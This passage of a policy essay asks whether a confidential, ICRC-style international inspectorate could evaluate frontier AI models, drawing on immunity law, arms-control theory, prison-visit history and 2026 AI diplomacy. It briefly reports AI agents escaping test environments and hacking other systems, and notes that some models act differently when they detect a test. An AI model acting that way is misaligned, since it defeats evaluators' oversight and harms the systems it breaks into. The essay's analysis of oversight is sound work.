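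China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so a Chinese evaluator who had examined an American model could face a lawful demand to describe it. The United States can also obtain data through the companies that store it. Raab-Gray and Marelli discuss the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, and similar laws in Britain and Australia, which let governments make agreements allowing one country's authorities to demand data directly from a service provider in the other for criminal or national security purposes. The United States has signed such agreements with Britain and Australia.

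Some of these laws also let a government forbid the provider from telling its customer about the demand. Raab-Gray and Marelli point out that the ICRC might therefore never learn of a demand for its data, and so could not object. The agreements signed so far do not expressly exempt the ICRC. An AI evaluator that rents computers from a cloud company is in a weaker position, because it would have no immunity to invoke even if it learned of the demand.

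Freedom of information laws matter most for government testers. The American law covers records held by federal agencies, and the British one covers ministries, including the department that contains the AI Security Institute. Both have exemptions for commercial secrets and national security, which would probably keep most test results closed. But officials apply the exemptions one request at a time, and the requester can appeal. A laboratory can therefore reasonably expect secrecy, but it lacks the treaty protection that the ICRC can cite.

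Whistleblower laws pose a different problem because they deliberately protect people who break a confidence. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Most people would want an inspector who discovered a crime to have that protection, but it would also let an American inspector lawfully take some of a Chinese laboratory's secrets to the US government. The interpreter in the Simić case was also willing to testify, but the tribunal did not let him. An AI body that asked for the same control over its staff would need a credible internal channel for inspectors who believed their superiors were concealing something dangerous.

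### What a treaty would have to grant

The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, which came into force in September 2023, is the closest model, because it was written for an organisation that stores its secrets on computers. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the ICRC, explain that immunity protects an organisation in legal proceedings. Inviolability goes further, requiring the state to leave the organisation's property and files alone in all circumstances and to protect them from others.

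Adapted to AI, the main provisions would be these:

1. Nobody may compel inspectors, former inspectors or contractors to disclose what they learned on duty. Luxembourg extends this protection even to employees of companies that service the ICRC's computers.
2. The body's files are inviolable wherever they are, including on rented servers. Luxembourg's police may not enter the ICRC's part of a data centre without permission, although the agreement presumes consent in a fire or a similar emergency.
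3. The state will not hack the body or intercept its communications. Luxembourg has promised not to interfere "by cyber means".
4. Intelligence laws, freedom of information laws and cross-border data agreements do not apply to the body's information. Luxembourg must state in any future data agreement covering criminal investigations that ICRC data falls outside it.
5. Governments and laboratories that receive findings must keep them confidential. For laboratories, this would need national legislation or a separate contract.
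6. The state will warn the body about threats to its computers. Luxembourg has agreed to do this, and the two sides still had to settle the procedure in a later agreement.

The body's host country could not grant all this alone. The United States and China would both have to agree, because each can issue orders to its own citizens and companies. China would have to exempt some of its citizens from a duty to help its intelligence services, and the United States would have to shield foreign inspectors from its courts and from Congress. Both would be large concessions to an organisation with no track record.

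Legal immunity is nevertheless realistic, because more than a hundred states have already given the ICRC something similar. The promise not to hack offers much less protection. When a state subpoenas an inspector, it acts openly and other states can protest, but the ICRC still could not name its hackers five months after it discovered the theft. To keep intruders out, an AI body would have to rely mostly on good security and on holding as little information as possible, perhaps along with hardware such as secure enclaves.

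### Does immunity shield wrongdoers?

The third judge in the Simić case, David Hunt, thought his colleagues had gone too far. In a separate opinion published with the decision (ICTY 1999), he accepted that the ICRC had a powerful interest in confidentiality but denied that the interest was absolute. He thought states' agreement to protect the ICRC in their own courts did not show that they had accepted the same rule for international criminal courts, which they created almost half a century after the Geneva Conventions.

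Hunt gave the examples of an ICRC employee who might be the only person able to prove an accused man innocent, and one whose evidence might be vital to convicting someone in a trial of exceptional importance. He wanted judges to decide whether to admit the evidence in such cases, though he did not say they should always admit it. He noted that some legal systems protect the identity of police informers but make an exception when an innocent person needs the information. He found it hard to accept that an accused person's liberty should depend on "the very body whose interests are at stake".

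The ICRC replies that its reports only pass on allegations, so a prosecutor would need evidence from other sources anyway. It also argues that using a report in court could hurt people far away. If a country prosecuted a returning foreign fighter with ICRC material, for instance, the armed group he had fought for might stop talking to the ICRC and refuse it access to the group's prisoners. The ICRC admits that such effects are difficult to measure, but it presumes that they outweigh the benefit to a single trial. It can waive the privilege in exceptional cases, and it argues that only it knows enough about its operations to judge when that is safe.

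This reply is fairly convincing for prisons, where detainees would lose most if inspectors were refused entry, but less so for a company that sells AI models. If the company's documents had the protection that the ICRC claims for a ministry's, emails in which its managers discussed an inspector's warning could not be used as evidence that they knew of the danger. A careless company might welcome inspectors for that reason.

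A treaty could limit the damage by following the exception in Rule 73 for independent evidence. The inspectors' reports and testimony would stay out of court, but judges could still examine the model, the laboratory's own tests and its records of how people used the system. The emails about the warning are harder to deal with. If courts can read them, the laboratory's lawyers will advise against letting the inspectors in. If courts cannot, people the model injures may be unable to prove that the company knew of the fault.

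## Consent: why a government or a laboratory would let an inspector in

An inspectorate with complete legal immunity and excellent computer security would still need permission to enter. The second premise is that a promise of confidentiality persuades governments and laboratories to let inspectors in when they would otherwise refuse. Prison visits provide a long record of how governments respond to such a promise, and research on arms control helps explain why they might still refuse.

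### Who lets the Red Cross in

Thomson and Jo (2013), in *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law*, studied which governments and rebel groups let the ICRC visit their detainees in 103 civil conflicts between 1991 and 2006. They left out wars between states, so the governments they studied were generally free to refuse. They worked out each side's decision from the ICRC's annual reports. In 1998, for example, the ICRC reported that Tajikistan had turned down repeated high-level requests because its law allowed detainees under investigation no outside contact, and Thomson and Jo recorded this as no visits. They then used an ordered probit, a statistical model for outcomes in ranked categories, to estimate which characteristics were associated with greater access.

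Democracies and governments that relied on foreign aid were more likely to admit the ICRC. Rebel groups were more likely to admit it if they had a legal political wing, relied on domestic support, controlled territory or had backing from abroad. Thomson and Jo conclude that both governments and rebels accept the ICRC because they want others to see them as legitimate.

The results for rebel groups are less certain than this summary suggests. The main analysis in *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law* assumes that the many groups with missing information allowed no visits. When the researchers used only the groups they had information on, the effect of a legal political wing remained, the effect of territory was weak, and the effect of foreign backing disappeared. They also found little evidence that one side opened its prisons because the other had, though they described their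 test as very rough.

The study can't show how much confidentiality matters, because the ICRC promised it both to governments that accepted and to those that did not. The characteristics that do seem to matter, democracy and reliance on foreign aid, are not very encouraging for AI, because the United States has only the first and China has neither.

Russia and Ukraine both have a treaty duty to admit ICRC delegates during their war. The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026) reports that the ICRC visited more than 9,800 prisoners of war on both sides between February 2022 and August 2026, mainly in Ukraine. Its last visit in Russia was in 2024. Reuters' *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026) reports that the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the lack of access on a trip to Russia in August 2026. UN investigators have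 gathered evidence of systematic torture in Russian detention centres, and Russia denies mistreating prisoners. Stanovych's *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (2026) reports that about 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners now face prosecution.

Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, partly on the grounds that Hamas would not let the ICRC see Israeli hostages. The ban stayed in place even after all the hostages had returned under an October 2025 agreement (Swan, 2026, *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel’s Supreme Court demands*). The Supreme Court overturned it in June 2026, relying partly on decades of precedent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners*.

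The government still did not let the delegates in. In late September the court held that the government was violating the June ruling and gave it until 11 October to explain how visits would resume. Israelinfo (2026), a Russian-language Israeli news site, reported that the judges imposed no penalty for contempt, and that in November they declined to strike down the Prison Service's strict new rules for ICRC visitors and closed the case.

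The ICRC offered Russia and Israel the same confidentiality before and after they stopped its visits, so the promise was clearly not enough to keep the prisons open. Confidentiality addresses one reason for refusing, the fear of publicity. Israel gave a reason unrelated to publicity, and a state that expects delegates to find torture may not want even a private report. Outsiders tend to assume the worst when a state refuses. Diakonia's *Opinion on ICRC Access to All Places of Detention* (2024), a legal opinion on Israel, argues that refusing access violates humanitarian law and raises serious concern that the authorities are ill-treating detainees. Both governments have refused despite such suspicion, Russia for two years and Israel for nearly three.

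### Why inspection can be dangerous for the inspected

Rival states also refuse inspections when they have no violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) explains this with a mathematical model of two states. One might secretly arm, and the other can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building its own weapons. Arming and fighting are expensive, so both would gain from a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and the second makes concessions in return. The first state can either admit inspectors or leave its rival to rely on spies and satellites.

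A deal will hold only if the state that might arm expects to lose by cheating. With the symbols slightly simplified, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the cheat's gain from becoming armed, k is the cost of the programme, and δ discounts future gains and losses. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

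Suppose a programme has a one in ten chance of succeeding in each period, and success would be worth five times the reward for complying. If we ignore the programme's cost and discounting, the condition becomes 0.1 + 0.9τ ≥ 0.5. The rival must then have at least a 44% chance of catching a programme that has not yet succeeded. Unless spies and satellites can provide that chance, the states need on-site inspectors to make a deal.

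But inspectors may also learn where a base is poorly defended, or how good the weapons not covered by the deal are. This knowledge gives the rival more reason to break the deal and attack. In the model, the inspected state is safe only if what the rival could get by attacking with the inspectors' knowledge, plus what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, is no more than the total value the states have to share. This limits how much the inspectors can see. In the example, if the inspected state could safely allow only enough access for a 30% chance of detection, no deal would be possible.

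In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result makes a discreet inspector look valuable.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of history. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide the weapons programmes and to protect Saddam. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still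 had weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. If France had found out, it would have had less reason to trust Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but they reached no agreement on armies or aircraft.

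During the cold war, most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered weapons that each side could count by satellite. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They got a treaty after narrowing the inspections to protect other military secrets.

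Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ widely, and the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The evidence that secrecy was the main obstacle is weakened by its reliance on what officials wrote and said, since officials who oppose a deal for other reasons can use secrecy as a respectable excuse. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks can block agreements mainly because inspections safe enough for one side are too weak to satisfy the other.

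Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how they would check it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. But an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreement possible, according to a summary by New Books Network.

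An AI inspectorate that only evaluated models would avoid part of this dispute, since neither country would have to give up a capability. But it would also have less to offer them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state accepts the risk because it receives concessions in return, and it may not receive any for allowing a visit that doesn't require it to limit anything.

They do suggest a solution that resembles the ICRC, in which a third party could inspect a state and reveal only whether it was complying. In principle, this would remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, the inspected state may fear that its rival has spies among the inspectors, as happened in Iraq, and the rival may fear that the inspector is biased and won't report a violation. This inspector would also disclose its finding to the rival, whereas the ICRC reports only to the detaining power.

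### Do governments trust international bodies with secrets?

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, is a better test of premise 2 than the ICRC because its ability to keep secrets has changed over time. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) analyses new data on when governments gave the agency intelligence about other countries' nuclear activities, alongside every known case of nuclear proliferation. It found that after the agency began protecting intelligence better, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

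The theory behind this is that useful information is often dangerous to publish. A government that exposes a violation may persuade others to act, but it may also reveal how it found out. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles, American intelligence officials complained that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that an international body can ease the problem if its officials use the information without passing it on.

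They apply the same reasoning to companies' commercial secrets, which makes the theory more relevant to AI laboratories. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. The Canadian government withheld much of the information that could have helped to clear it, even though this made it look guiltier. A laboratory with a safe model could face the same choice if the proof of safety would also help its competitors.

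The IAEA findings are the best evidence for premise 2, but they concern governments that were mostly informing on others. Those governments risked losing a source if the information leaked, whereas a government that admits AI inspectors exposes its own laboratories. The IAEA also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, which may have helped reduce the number of suspected facilities.

Secrecy can create distrust as well. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that governments with good intelligence gain influence over the IAEA because they choose what to show it. Russia was unhappy with how the agency handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. In 2012 Russia argued that member states should formally approve the agency's plans for its inspection system (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts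 that sharing intelligence is risky for both spy agencies and inspectorates, but considers it critical to effective verification. An AI inspectorate that followed up tips from the CIA would probably detect more, but it would have much more difficulty gaining access to China.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft under which states would declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits to them, and face an investigation if another member accused them of cheating. The draft included rules on confidentiality and let the inspected state restrict what visitors saw.

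On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft and that no redrafting would change this. He said the draft would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" and do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits for years, because a visitor might learn how a company made a valuable product. The government had secrets too, and that September the New York Times revealed that it had been running classified biodefence projects, some of them close to the limits of what the convention allows.

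The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate. Mahley's objections fit the case where Coe and Vaynman's model predicts no deal, because inspections would reveal too much about honest members and too little about dishonest ones. The United States rejected the draft even though it promised confidentiality, which also counts against a strong version of premise 2. But Washington also thought the inspections would not work, so it is hard to tell how much difference better protection of secrets would have made.

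The United States had accepted inspections of its chemical industry only four years earlier, when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons usually require large plants and large quantities of material, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe using equipment that has ordinary medical uses. AI resembles biology more than chemistry in this respect. The same AI model can repair a bank's software and look for weaknesses in a power company's network. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty that states want to restrain a military technology without losing its civilian benefits.

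### What a laboratory or a government would be afraid of

A laboratory's most obvious fear is theft. Its weights and training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and they would be worth most to the foreign competitors whose government helped choose the inspectors. A promise of confidentiality offers little protection against a dishonest inspector or a break-in.

The laboratory's lawyers would worry that people the model injured might use an inspector's warning against the company in court. Inspection also delays sales, and a company that waits a month for a test result gives a competitor time to release a better model. Confidentiality would not reduce these losses from delay, but a rule that gave every leading laboratory the same waiting period would, because no company would fall behind another by complying.

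Some companies also worry about what voluntary testing might lead to. A June 2026 US executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Asia Society reports that many in the industry are uncomfortable with the order's classified process, and that some people see even voluntary review as the start of a licensing system.

Even so, laboratories do let testers in. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The companies had no legal duty to agree. They presumably expected discretion, but they also had other reasons, such as keeping on good terms with a government that regulates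 them and buys from them.

Sometimes the testers know things that the company can't find out for itself. Since April 2024 the US nuclear weapons agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The tests take place in a top-secret setting because the correct answers are classified. Anthropic and the agency then developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers. An international inspectorate would be more welcome if it could offer similar expertise, but governments are unlikely to entrust nuclear secrets to a body that also employs their rival's citizens.

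Governments also fear that a visit could reveal how strong their country is. Under the June order, American agencies are developing a test of whether a model has advanced hacking abilities, which will be classified. Asia Society explains that publishing the test's thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American offensive and defensive cyber operations. If Washington won't publish its test, it will be reluctant to let foreigners run a similar one on the same models.

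A visit could also reveal weakness, as Britain feared in the 1930s. Inspectors at a Chinese laboratory might learn how short it was of advanced chips. They might also find evidence that it had trained its model on the answers of another company's model, a practice called distillation that American officials accuse Chinese companies of using. Beijing could reasonably expect Washington to use either discovery to tighten its export controls. Laboratories in both countries also work for their armed forces, so an inspector examining a commercial model might come across a military one.

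The usual answer to such fears is reciprocity, in which each government would accept inspectors at home to get them into the other country. This could work if both valued what they learned about the rival more than what they revealed. Laboratories' foreign competitors would face the same tests and delay. If several governments accepted the inspectorate's results, a company might also avoid repeating the tests in each market.

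The exchange would not be equal, though. Several leading Chinese companies publish their weights, so American testers can study those models without permission, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret. The American government may therefore feel that it would give away more than it received. During the cold war the position was reversed. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States favoured inspections because it believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, while the Soviet Union resisted them.

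Reciprocity can also work against inspection. Israel cited the treatment of its hostages as a reason to keep the ICRC out of its prisons. If one country expelled the AI inspectors after a quarrel over Taiwan or trade, the other would probably do the same within days.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

Some of the companies an inspectorate would visit say they want international oversight. In May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026).

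OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave more detail in the Financial Times in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that his forum would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. He cited the IAEA, aviation safety rules and financial standards as models. Access to the technology would give a government a reason beyond confidentiality to accept inspection. It would attract countries without advanced AI far more than China, which has its own. Altman did not say how the rules would be enforced.

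The White House has been hostile to this kind of institution. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Its policy in 2026 has been consistent with that. The June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part at working level in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, and that its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. Washington would object less to an evaluator that published nothing and could not block a release than to a regulator, but no American official appears to have proposed such an evaluator.

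China's government speaks much more warmly about international cooperation and is building its own institution for it. By the end of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in the city. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to innovate together. Beijing could support that sort of cooperation and still refuse to let foreigners test unreleased Chinese models.

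Some Chinese scholars favour outside checks. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) argues that the two countries should not wait until they trust each other. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and wants Chinese, American and other scientists to decide together what to test. She thinks cryptography could let outsiders confirm what a model had done without seeing its weights. She also explains why Beijing distrusts the present arrangements. In her view, American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools for shutting out competitors. An inspectorate led by the United States, as OpenAI proposes, would face this objection.

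The American and Chinese governments are at least talking. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis that summer. An earlier round of talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president. The two countries' only concrete agreement on AI came later in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one or two years and to lead to technical exchanges and limited confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

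Pressure from elsewhere grew in the autumn. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026).

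Several companies have said publicly that they would accept some outside testing, and they appear more willing than the governments. None of their proposals depends on a promise of confidentiality like the ICRC's. The two governments that matter most have not said what terms, if any, would persuade them to admit a foreign inspector.

### Access without consent

The European Union can require laboratories to let inspectors in. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand technical access, including to source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

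Article 78 of the Act requires officials and experts who see a company's secrets to protect them, but the company cannot refuse them access. The Commission can also act publicly against a company, which an evaluator who depended on an invitation would hesitate to do.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the Act exempts research.

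The main limit of compulsion is that Europe can make demands of American and Chinese companies because they want to sell to Europeans. A company that finds the demands too intrusive can withhold a product from Europe. Europe also has much less power over a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, and the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

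The American and Chinese governments can each pass laws that compel the laboratories on their own territory, so an agreement between them could make a laboratory's consent unnecessary. But neither government can compel the other, so an inspectorate that works in both countries needs the consent of both.

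## Silence: what it achieves and what it costs

Inspecting a laboratory achieves little unless the laboratory fixes what the inspectors find. Premise 3 is that findings given in private will change conduct. Researchers have fairly good evidence that prison monitoring reduces abuse, but very little on whether it works when the monitors keep their findings private. In several well-known cases, the ICRC kept quiet and the abuse continued.

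### Does private monitoring work?

The largest attempt to measure the effect of monitoring is Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), commissioned by the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), a Geneva organisation. It covers 16 countries from 1984 to 2014, including the United Kingdom, Turkey, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Peru. The researchers scored each country on 66 preventive measures, such as whether police promptly told a detainee's family about the arrest. They also scored torture in each country from 0 to 5, based on how frequent, severe and widespread it was.

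APT's summary of the results, *Yes, Torture Prevention Works*, reports that the most effective measures protect people in their first hours and days of custody. Under these measures, police tell the family, let the detainee see a lawyer and have an independent doctor examine him. When the researchers analysed all the groups of measures together, good detention practice was the only group with a strong and statistically significant link to less torture. APT also says on its website that monitoring has a clear effect, but the joint analysis supports a weaker conclusion, because countries that allow monitoring may also protect detainees in other ways.

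Intensive monitoring clearly improved police procedures in Georgia, where staff of the Public Defender visited every police station in the capital every few days from late 2004 to 2006. But concern about torture then moved to the country's prisons, whose population was growing fast. In Turkey, stricter rules for formal custody led police to hold more people unofficially. An AI company could similarly respond to inspection by moving risky work to a model the inspectors did not know about.

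Petersen points out in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that Carver and Handley left out ill-treatment short of torture and did not analyse how the preventive measures affect one another. The first omission matters for the ICRC because much of its work concerns overcrowding, poor food and bad medical care.

The study can't settle premise 3, because it scored a country higher if its monitors published their findings or if it let international visitors publish theirs. The results therefore mix the effect of monitoring with the effect of publication. APT names the ICRC's visits in Ethiopia among those that helped improve safeguards, but one favourable example is weak evidence for a method the ICRC uses worldwide.

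Governments admit the ICRC because it keeps its findings confidential, but that confidentiality also makes its results hard to measure. Outsiders can't compare its reports from one year to the next, because the files stay closed for decades. Rony Brauman, a former president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, Doctors Without Borders), therefore had to leave out the prison visits when he compared the two organisations' work in Syria. Even with the reports, a researcher measuring the visits' effect would need to know how a government would have treated its prisoners without them, and the governments that admit the ICRC may be the ones already willing to improve.

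An AI inspectorate could measure its results more easily. If it found a way around a model's safeguards, it could try the same attack a month later to see whether it still worked. It could also publish the share of faults that laboratories had fixed, without describing the faults themselves. But there are so few leading laboratories that readers might guess which one had a bad record.

Some evidence already suggests that AI companies act on private warnings. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The public knows about this case because OpenAI chose to describe it. The repair also cost the company little. A laboratory would find it much harder to act on a private warning to postpone its most valuable product for six months.

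### The appeal of October 1942

In the summer of 1942 the ICRC considered a public appeal about the conduct of the war. According to the ICRC's own account, the draft raised four concerns: the bombing of civilian centres; the tightening of the blockade; the deportation, hostage-taking and massacre of civilians; and the fate of prisoners of war whom the 1929 Geneva Convention did not protect. The persecution of the Jews came under only one of the four.

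The official who drafted the appeal said in an interview held by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the ICRC knew no more and no less than governments did. It had heard rumours, which turned into suspicions, and by October 1942 "one knew deep down that terrible things were happening" in certain camps.

The committee's members gave their opinions in writing and then met on 14 October. Philipp Etter, a committee member and president of Switzerland that year, attended and argued against the appeal. The committee decided not to issue it. The ICRC has since written that the minutes and letters give an impression of helplessness, and that even the appeal's firmest supporters thought it would change nothing.

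The ICRC also risked losing its access to captured Allied soldiers. Germany held most of them, and the ICRC was visiting them and delivering their food parcels. In the anniversary issue of the ICRC's journal (International Review of the Red Cross, *ICRC*, 2012), the historian Sébastien Farré describes a committee in which some members wanted to help the deportees and others opposed anything that might endanger the visits and parcels.

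The ICRC had privately sent Germany a note on 24 September asking it to let foreign detainees in the concentration camps receive letters and parcels, as interned civilians could. The note had no effect. In January 1943 Germany did allow parcels for foreign detainees whose names and camps the ICRC knew, but Farré attributes this to an earlier decision by Himmler, the head of the SS. Farré estimates that the ICRC sent 751,000 parcels to deportees during the war, compared with more than 24 million to soldiers from the western Allied countries.

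Nobody can know what an ICRC appeal would have achieved. On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments publicly condemned Germany's extermination of the Jews, and the killing continued, which supports the members who expected an appeal to have no effect. But people who dismissed the Allied statement as propaganda might have believed the ICRC, and some of those in danger might have hidden or fled.

Jean-Claude Favez, the historian to whom the ICRC opened its archives in the 1980s, concluded that it "really should have spoken out" about the Holocaust. The ICRC now agrees that it failed. Its president, Peter Maurer, said in 2015 that it had "lost its moral compass" (The Forward, *Red Cross Admits World War II Failings as Holocaust Spread*). Under its 2012 policy, the members' belief that a public appeal would change nothing would no longer rule one out.

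Farré thinks the argument about silence has distracted historians from how little the ICRC did in the camps, and how late. It transported about 6,100 people at the end of the war, while the Swedish Red Cross evacuated roughly 17,000 from Germany after its vice-president, Count Bernadotte, negotiated with Himmler, also in private. Part of the ICRC's failure, therefore, was not pressing hard enough in private, and a public appeal would not have made up for that.

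### A staged inspection

After the Germans deported Danish Jews to Theresienstadt, a ghetto and camp north of Prague, Denmark pressed Germany to allow a visit. Two Danish officials and an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, visited on 23 June 1944. According to the ICRC, Rossel had been a delegate for only three months and had never had contact with civilians imprisoned by the Nazis. His more experienced colleagues were away, and the man who had led the negotiations was on holiday.

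The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt* describes how the Germans had planted gardens, painted houses and renovated barracks. They had also deported more people from the ghetto shortly before the visit. holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* adds that the Germans checked the route several times, told prisoners to wear their best clothes and kept disabled people off the street. Rossel could speak to only one inhabitant, Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, who gave a welcome speech.

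Rossel wrote a favourable report. He accepted the German claim that prisoners were not normally sent on from Theresienstadt. In fact, trains had been taking them to Auschwitz, and the deportations resumed after the visit and continued until October.

The ICRC refused to publicise Rossel's impressions. Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* describes a September 1944 message in which an American official explained that the ICRC feared German propaganda and did not want to upset the Nazis. Silence probably did some good, since the report was wrong and publishing it would have helped the Germans. But it also gave people who knew better, such as escaped prisoners, less chance to contradict Rossel.

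The ICRC also had a reason to want the visit to succeed. The Allies let food for deportees through their blockade only if delegates visited the camps to check that it arrived. Farré thinks the ICRC was probably letting itself be duped, because its visits to camps usually consisted of a meeting with the officers. AI inspectors who depended on a laboratory's goodwill for their next visit would be similarly tempted not to look too closely. Their test results could also mislead them, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

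### Biafra and the founding of Médecins Sans Frontières

In 1967 Biafra, in eastern Nigeria, declared independence. The Nigerian government blockaded it, and by 1968 its people were starving. According to the usual story, French doctors working there for the Red Cross were so angry at having to keep quiet about a genocide that they broke with the ICRC and in 1971 founded MSF, an organisation that would speak out. Bernard Kouchner, a co-founder, later wrote that he had not wanted to repeat the ICRC's mistake of the Second World War.

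Historians have corrected much of this. In the International Review of the Red Cross, Marie-Luce Desgrandchamps shows that the ICRC tolerated and even welcomed the French doctors' public statements about its work. In the same issue, Brauman notes that the ICRC's journal reprinted long extracts from an article Kouchner and a colleague had written for *Le Monde*. The two later returned to Biafra, again with the Red Cross. MSF's first charter forbade its members to express opinions publicly about governments that accepted their help, a rule MSF kept until 1991. Brauman dates the legend of a break over silence to the end of the 1970s.

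The ICRC had also spoken publicly about the famine. In late spring 1968 it launched an appeal, "SOS Biafra", calling for an end to the blockade. It did not tell the Nigerian government beforehand, and the appeal worsened their relations. The ICRC nevertheless ran an airlift into Biafra from September 1968. In June 1969 the Nigerian government arrested the head of its operation, Auguste Lindt, and declared him unwelcome. The Nigerian air force shot down a Red Cross aircraft, and the ICRC suspended the airlift. Desgrandchamps gives several reasons for the quarrel, including Lindt's manner, so the appeal alone does not explain the loss of access.

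The ICRC was much less willing to accuse the Nigerian government of crimes. Some of its staff wanted it to denounce the bombing of civilian targets. In 1969 the organisation decided to draw up more precise rules on when it should do so.

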